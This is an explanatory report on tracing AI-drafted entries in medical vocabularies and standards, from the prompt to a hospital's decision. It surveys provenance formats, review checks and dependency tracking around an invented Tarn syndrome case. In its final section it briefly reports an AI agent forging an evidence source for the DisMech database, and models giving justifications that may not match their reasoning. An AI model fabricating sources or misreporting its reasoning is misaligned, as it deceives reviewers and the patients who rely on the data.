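Suppose a doctor discovers that the drug alert failed for a patient with Tarn syndrome. To learn why the entry lacks the aorta, someone has to trace the error back from the alert to the editor's chat with a language model. This requires a provenance record, which shows who or what produced a text, from which sources, when, and who checked it. The standards body also has to trace the faulty entry forward to every hospital and insurer that loaded it, so that they can correct their systems. For that it needs a list of users, which even a perfect provenance record does not contain.

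Formats exist for both recording and tracing AI contributions, but most were designed for software, scientific data or patient records. None traces an AI-drafted line all the way from the prompt to a hospital's decision.

### Formats that record where a text came from

The most general format is PROV, which W3C published in 2013. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality or reliability. W3C's *PROV-DM* describes how to link these. In a PROV record for Tarn syndrome, the finished entry and the medical article used to draft it would be entities, the drafting session that produced the entry would be an activity, and the editor and the language model would be agents. PROV can therefore describe a model's part in a text quite precisely. But Dublin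 Core, which maintains vocabularies for describing documents and data, notes that PROV is deliberately neutral about the field it serves, so an editor can leave the model out without breaking any rule.

SSSOM, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings, has the narrower purpose of recording links between vocabularies, such as a hospital's own term and the matching SNOMED CT code. According to Mapping Commons' *The SSSOM data model*, every link must have a justification, meaning the kind of reasoning behind it. Mapping Commons' *SSSOM Official Data Model Documentation* lists the author, reviewer, tool, tool version, date and confidence as optional. The permitted justifications in Mapping Commons' *mapping_justification* include manual curation and matching by similar wording. None is specific to language models, but an author can name a model in the tool field.

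An author can fill in that field once for a whole file, and software must then treat every link in the file as the tool's work. If a person made 50 of a file's 500 links by hand, the record would wrongly credit the tool with those 50 unless the author filled in the field row by row.

Programmers use a simpler method. When they save a change to shared code, they write a short message, which can end with a line naming an AI tool. The coding agent Claude Code adds such a line by default. The Linux kernel project asks contributors for an "Assisted-by" line with the tool and model version, and forbids AI tools from adding the line in which a person certifies the right to submit the code. Ontologies like Mondo are hosted on GitHub, so their editors could adopt the same practice with almost no extra work. But the label covers a whole change rather than a particular line of code, and a contributor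 can delete it before submitting.

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a draft guide for health data, which FHIR divides into units called resources, such as one lab result. If AI influenced any part of a resource, the guide requires the system that produced the resource to attach the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). An optional provenance record can add the model and its version, the prompt, the data the model received and the person who reviewed the output. Software must not treat a missing provenance record as evidence that no AI was involved.

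John Moehrke, one of the guide's contributors, distinguishes in *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025) between data that an AI wrote, data that an AI recommended and a person approved, and data that a person wrote with some help from an AI. The compulsory label is the same for all three, so a doctor can't tell from it whether AI generated a whole diagnosis or only tidied a sentence. The guide also relies on the system that produces the data to label its own use of AI, so text that a doctor pastes into a record from a private chatbot can go unlabelled.

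### Whether HL7's guide covers schemas

HL7's guide is about patient data and covers only "health data represented in FHIR". Its examples include a blood culture result, an appendectomy and a draft decision on whether an insurer will cover a treatment, but none is an AI-drafted vocabulary or schema.

A standards body could still technically put the label on a schema, such as a new code system. FHIR stores code systems and data structures as resources too, and the guide's diagram attaches the label and the provenance record to "Any FHIR Resource". Whether the guide would require this is debatable, since the rule covers every AI-influenced resource but the stated scope covers only health data. The scope is probably the better indication of what HL7 meant.

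Even if a standards body did label its code system, the label would not carry over to patient records that use the codes. When a doctor diagnoses Tarn syndrome and enters 9001, the record correctly has no AIAST label, because AI helped write the definition behind the code and not the record itself. A hospital that searched its records for AI involvement would find the notes that a chatbot summarised, but would miss every patient whose alert failed because a chatbot had drafted the vocabulary.

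The guide's record of its own authorship has the same gap. HL7 credits nine named contributors "and various LLM tools used and controlled by the above contributors", but doesn't identify which parts the tools helped to write. Since the first ballot, HL7 has made the label compulsory and excluded the detection of AI use from the guide's scope. The late-2026 build is still marked as unauthorised for publication, so the scope could change again.

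### Checks on what AI may write into engineering models

All these formats depend on somebody filling them in. Gower, Henshaw and Ji (2026), in *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE*, propose software that would refuse an AI's contribution until the record is complete. Their subject is the engineering model, a machine-readable description of a product's parts, requirements and values. If an AI system proposed a new thrust value for a rocket engine, eight checks would apply:

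1. The value must point to a source or calculation, or openly declare that it does not have one yet.
2. It must have a status from a fixed list, such as design target, assumption or verified result.
3. Anyone who lowers a value's status must give a name, a date and a reason.
4. A safety-critical value needs a full provenance record and a working link to its evidence.
5. The software rejects unsigned AI contributions and holds signed ones in quarantine.
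6. A reviewer other than the proposer must approve a contribution before it leaves quarantine.
7. No value may depend on itself, directly or through other values.
8. Each identifier must lead to exactly one item.

Nobody has built or tested these checks. Gower and colleagues tested only the other half of their proposal, helping AI systems read a model correctly. They used a public reconstruction of the Apollo 11 mission, which specifies five engines for the rocket's first stage but doesn't link that number to the thrust the rocket needs. Five engines at 6,770 kilonewtons each produce 33,850, below the stated minimum of 34,500, and nothing in the reconstruction flags the difference.

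The researchers asked three commercial language models 15 questions, such as why the rocket had five engines rather than four or six. When the prompts imitated deadline pressure, nine of 15 answers contained claims that the reconstruction could not support, all of them historically plausible. The researchers then added a hand-written layer of sources and statuses. When instructed to respect it, the models gave one unsupported answer in 45 trials, and the layer halved the failures under deadline pressure. The results are encouraging, but the test was small, and the same people proposed the layer, wrote it and ran the test.

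For a medical vocabulary, the quarantine would probably be the most useful of the eight checks, because it would guarantee that every AI-drafted entry had a named author and a named reviewer. But the Tarn syndrome entry could pass all eight. Its parent, "disorder of joint", is correct and has a good source, and the checks apply to what an AI adds, so they could miss that the model left out the aorta.

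### Finding everyone who used a flawed text

Software companies build products from other people's code, so they have had to work out how to trace a component to the products that use it. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, their suppliers and versions, and the dependencies between them. When a serious flaw in the widely used Log4j library became public in December 2021, companies that had these lists could search them for the library, while others had to examine their programs one at a time.

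An AI bill of materials extends a software bill of materials to cover the models and datasets inside a product. For the emergency department's triage system, it would list the model that ranks patients but not the chatbot that drafted the schema's pain field, because the chatbot isn't part of the system. The list would help trace the chatbot's contribution only if it included the schema as a component, with its version, and the schema had its own provenance record.

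Standards can similarly use versioned dependencies, where a specification names the exact edition of every other specification it relies on. HL7's list for the transparency guide shows why this matters. The guide relies directly on version 7.5.0 of HL7's shared terminology, but also on a privacy guide built in 2023, which brings in version 5.1.0 of the same terminology. If HL7 had corrected a code between those versions, the old error could still enter through the privacy guide.

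A public index can reverse lists of dependencies to show which specifications use a given one. The index that HL7 hosts shows no specifications that use the ballot version of the transparency guide. But it covers only published specifications, so a hospital that had built the guide into its software would not appear.

Some links between vocabularies are inferred from other links. If one vocabulary's "pluripotent stem cell" matches another's, and that one matches a third's, software can infer that the first and third match. Hoyt's *Transparent provenance for derived semantic mappings in SSSOM* proposes an optional field that names the links behind an inferred one. If an AI-suggested link later proves wrong, software could then find every link inferred from it. Two software libraries already support the field.

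*Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (Stummer, 2026) proposes seven designs. One of them, the Terminology Version Gate, stores each code in a patient's record with the edition of the vocabulary it came from. If a researcher searches records coded in several editions, the software translates the codes with official conversion tables and sets aside any that it can't translate. A hospital would also have to test each new edition before using it, as programmers do when they change the structure of a database. Stummer knew of no system that already treats vocabulary updates this way.

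This would help with Tarn syndrome. Once the standards body had published a corrected edition, a hospital could identify every decision it made under the faulty ones. But the conversion tables alone would not show the correction, because the code stays 9001 and only its parents change. The hospital would also have to compare the hierarchies of the two editions, which ordinary software can do.

Another of Stummer's designs tags data that an AI system influenced, recording the model's version and whether a clinician changed the suggestion. If more than 15% of the data for training a new model had this tag, automatic training would stop until someone investigated. Stummer offers 15% as a starting point, not a measured threshold. Like HL7's label, the tag is attached to a patient's data and not to the vocabulary.

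Stummer reports no empirical validation of the designs, and none has run in a working hospital system. Only one, a monitor for shifts in how doctors use codes, comes with sample code, about 250 lines that run on invented data. The designs are sensible engineering, but their cost and their effect on patients are unknown.

### Reconstructing a definition's path afterwards

Without such records, people have to work out where a text came from by comparing documents. Sun and colleagues did this for definitions of "AI system" and "AI model". They copied the definitions word for word from laws, standards and policy papers, then followed citations and shared wording back to earlier texts. They also screened 896 academic papers, of which 37 qualified.

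The OECD definitions, on which most of the others are based, drew heavily on a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the textbook, a model is an agent's picture of how the world works. It predicts what an action would do but doesn't choose the action. In 2022 the OECD still defined a model similarly, as a representation of a system's surroundings. By 2024 it defined a model as a core component that turns inputs into outputs, which fits a chatbot much better. Laws and standards had meanwhile borrowed from different versions of the definition, so people can now use "model" to mean different things.

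The study shows that tracing after the fact can work, but the conditions were unusually good. The documents are public and dated, they often cite each other, and institutions tend to copy legal definitions word for word. By contrast, an editor who pastes a field definition from a chatbot leaves no citation, and two similar definitions may have come from the same model even if neither author saw the other's. Tracing the wording of two terms also took eight researchers, and a vocabulary like SNOMED CT has hundreds of thousands of terms.

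Sun and colleagues traced definitions from one document to another. They did not follow them into a regulator's decision about a particular company.

### One code from prompt to hospital release

The table gives a complete but invented record for Tarn syndrome. The right-hand column describes what usually happens to each part of the record today.

| Step | What a complete record would contain | Where it breaks today |
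|---|---|---|
| Prompt, 2 March | The editor's request, the model's name and version, and the medical article the editor supplied | Stays in the editor's chat account, if the editor keeps it |
| Model's answer | A draft with one parent, "disorder of joint" | Stays in the same account |
| Editing, 3 March | The editor changed a synonym and kept the parent | The editing history names the editor, but names the model only if the editor adds a label |
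| Review, 20 March | A joint specialist approved the entry and did not check the heart or blood vessels | Projects often record who approved a change, but seldom what the reviewer checked |
| Publication, 1 July | Code 9001 enters the July edition, with a link to everything above | The edition contains the code but not the drafting record |
| Insurer's list, 10 August | "Disorder of aorta, and everything beneath it", calculated from the July edition | The insurer knows this, but the standards body doesn't |
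| Hospital release, 14 September | The hospital loads the July edition, and its drug alert starts to use it | The hospital knows this, but the standards body may not |
| Decision, 3 October | The software checked 9001 against the July edition and showed no alert | Software rarely keeps a record of an alert that did not fire |

One especially damaging gap in the record falls between the chat and the editing history, which doesn't show that a model contributed. Kingsland's ordinances can be traced to a model only because one official handed over the chats. Disclosure policies could close this gap, but a general acknowledgement in the finished document would not identify the entry for 9001 as one the model contributed to.

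The other damaging break in the record occurs at publication, because the standards body keeps the drafting history while only the users have a record of who uses the vocabulary. A permanent link from each code to its drafting history would be easy to add. Compiling a list of users is harder, since anyone may copy a free vocabulary without telling its publisher.

The missing alert in the last row is a problem for any kind of tracing, because it leaves no notice like the letter that follows a refused insurance claim. Somebody has to suspect the vocabulary before anyone investigates. Once somebody does suspect it, the hospital could find the affected patients from its stored diagnosis codes, without any provenance record.

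Hospitals in the United States are about to receive less information about AI. Since January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool, such as a warning for sepsis, has had to give its users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the national health IT office (ONC) removed the requirement in October. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) gives reduced burden and support for innovation as reasons for the rule, most of which takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October.

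The 31 facts described predictive tools, so they would not have shown who drafted a vocabulary entry. But a regulator that has just dropped this requirement for AI inside hospital software seems unlikely to demand a provenance record for AI that worked on the vocabulary the software uses.

### Matching scrutiny to dependence

Since specialists can't review every line, Gower and colleagues would vary the amount of review. Safety-critical values would get a complete second-party review, while less important ones could enter under a standing policy, with people checking a sample. Someone still has to decide which lines are critical, and two existing schemes suggest doing this by counting who depends on each line.

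The Open Source Security Foundation's Criticality Score ranks free software projects from 0 to 1, so that people know which ones most need attention. It combines signals such as a project's age, its number of contributors and how many other projects mention it. Each signal is on a logarithmic scale. In the original formula, a count of dependents *S* contributes

log(1 + *S*) ÷ log(1 + 500,000)

up to a maximum of 1, before weighting. A project with 50 dependents gets 0.30, and one with 5,000 gets 0.65. The scale stops a few giant projects from making everything else look unimportant.

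Financial regulators use judgement as well as counting to decide which technology suppliers are critical. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, European supervisors consider how much disruption a supplier's failure would cause, how important the firms that rely on it are, whether those firms use it for essential work, and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 companies as critical, including large cloud providers. They can inspect these companies and make recommendations to them. Financial firms must also keep a register of their technology contracts, which gives supervisors the list of users required for forward tracing.

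Applying either scheme to AI-drafted standards would extend its scope. The Criticality Score ranks code projects, and the financial rules cover whether a supplier's service is secure and keeps running, not whether the supplier words its definitions well. Neither approach appears to have been tried on a vocabulary or schema.

The extension has some appeal. SNOMED CT would deserve close attention under the financial test because it is hard to replace: a hospital can't easily move its records to another vocabulary. A score based on dependence is also the same whether a person or an AI did the drafting, so it catches old human errors and doesn't reward authors for hiding their use of chatbots.

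A new line of a standard is easiest to review when it is first written, but nothing depends on it yet. A standards body could deal with this by reviewing the line again when its use passes some threshold, such as when a law first cites it or a large vendor first builds it into an alert. Free standards are a harder case, because their users sign no contracts that a regulator could list in a register.

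Counting also favours common conditions. Few systems will refer to Tarn syndrome by name, so its entry would score low even though a missed alert could kill someone. The heavily used category is "disorder of aorta", which is missing from the entry's parents in the draft, so a scoring tool that checked only those parents would not connect the two. A standards body could list its most heavily used categories and ask a specialist which of them each new disease belongs to. This would have exposed the missing aorta category, and it takes less time than reviewing everything the model wrote.

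### Cost, false labels and unread records

The time needed for record-keeping depends mostly on whether staff or software enters the records. Kakao's staff could write a SNOMED CT concept in about three minutes with their software. If a provenance record took one extra minute per concept, 34,401 concepts would need about 573 more hours of work. A drafting tool that automatically saved the prompt, model version and date would eliminate most of that extra work. But prompts can contain confidential material, and HL7 warns that they may include patient data, so somebody would also have to decide who may read them.

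Gower and colleagues point out that earlier efforts to trace engineering requirements failed because the people who had to supply the information were not the ones who benefited from it. A vocabulary editor has the same problem, since the record they fill in benefits a hospital that has to investigate an alert years later. Gower and colleagues propose having the AI system draft its own record, so that software does the work.

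That solution makes false labels more likely. In *LLM Driven Justified Ontology Alignment*, Conde-Herreros, Hannah and colleagues had four language models match terms between small ontologies about academic conferences and fill in SSSOM's fields, including the justification for each match and the model's confidence in it. GPT-5.4 did best overall, with an F1 score between 0.82 and 0.92. An expert found most of the justifications coherent, but the models tended to declare an exact match where the terms were merely related. For instance, they treated "conference paper" as the same as "paper", although it is only one kind of paper. The smaller models also left out some fields.

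A model's justification for a link may not reflect how it reached its answer, and a tidy justification may make a wrong link look more trustworthy. The drafting software should therefore record everything it can capture directly, such as the date, the model version and the text of the prompt, and the model should supply only the explanation.

Labels can also mislead by being applied too widely. HL7's definition of an AI algorithm includes any computer logic that might affect how much people can trust the data. If hospitals apply it literally, most records could end up with the AIAST label, and doctors would learn to ignore it. A label that named the kind of contribution, as in Moehrke's three categories, would be harder to apply but would give readers some reason to pay attention to it.

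The hardest problem is documentation that nobody reads. Gower and colleagues say their checks cannot prevent rubber-stamped reviews, and their planned measure of success would count missing reviews but not careless ones. Links to evidence have a similar weakness, because a working link can lead to a fake source, as happened when an agent forged one for the DisMech database.

A standards body could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding known errors, including omissions, to a small sample of drafts and counting how many the reviewers find before the drafts go any further. If they caught nine in ten wrong parents in a hierarchy but only two in ten missing ones, the body would know that their signatures were weak evidence that nothing had been left out, however complete the files looked. The test needs no new format or cooperation from AI companies, and it would work just as well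 on text that people wrote.
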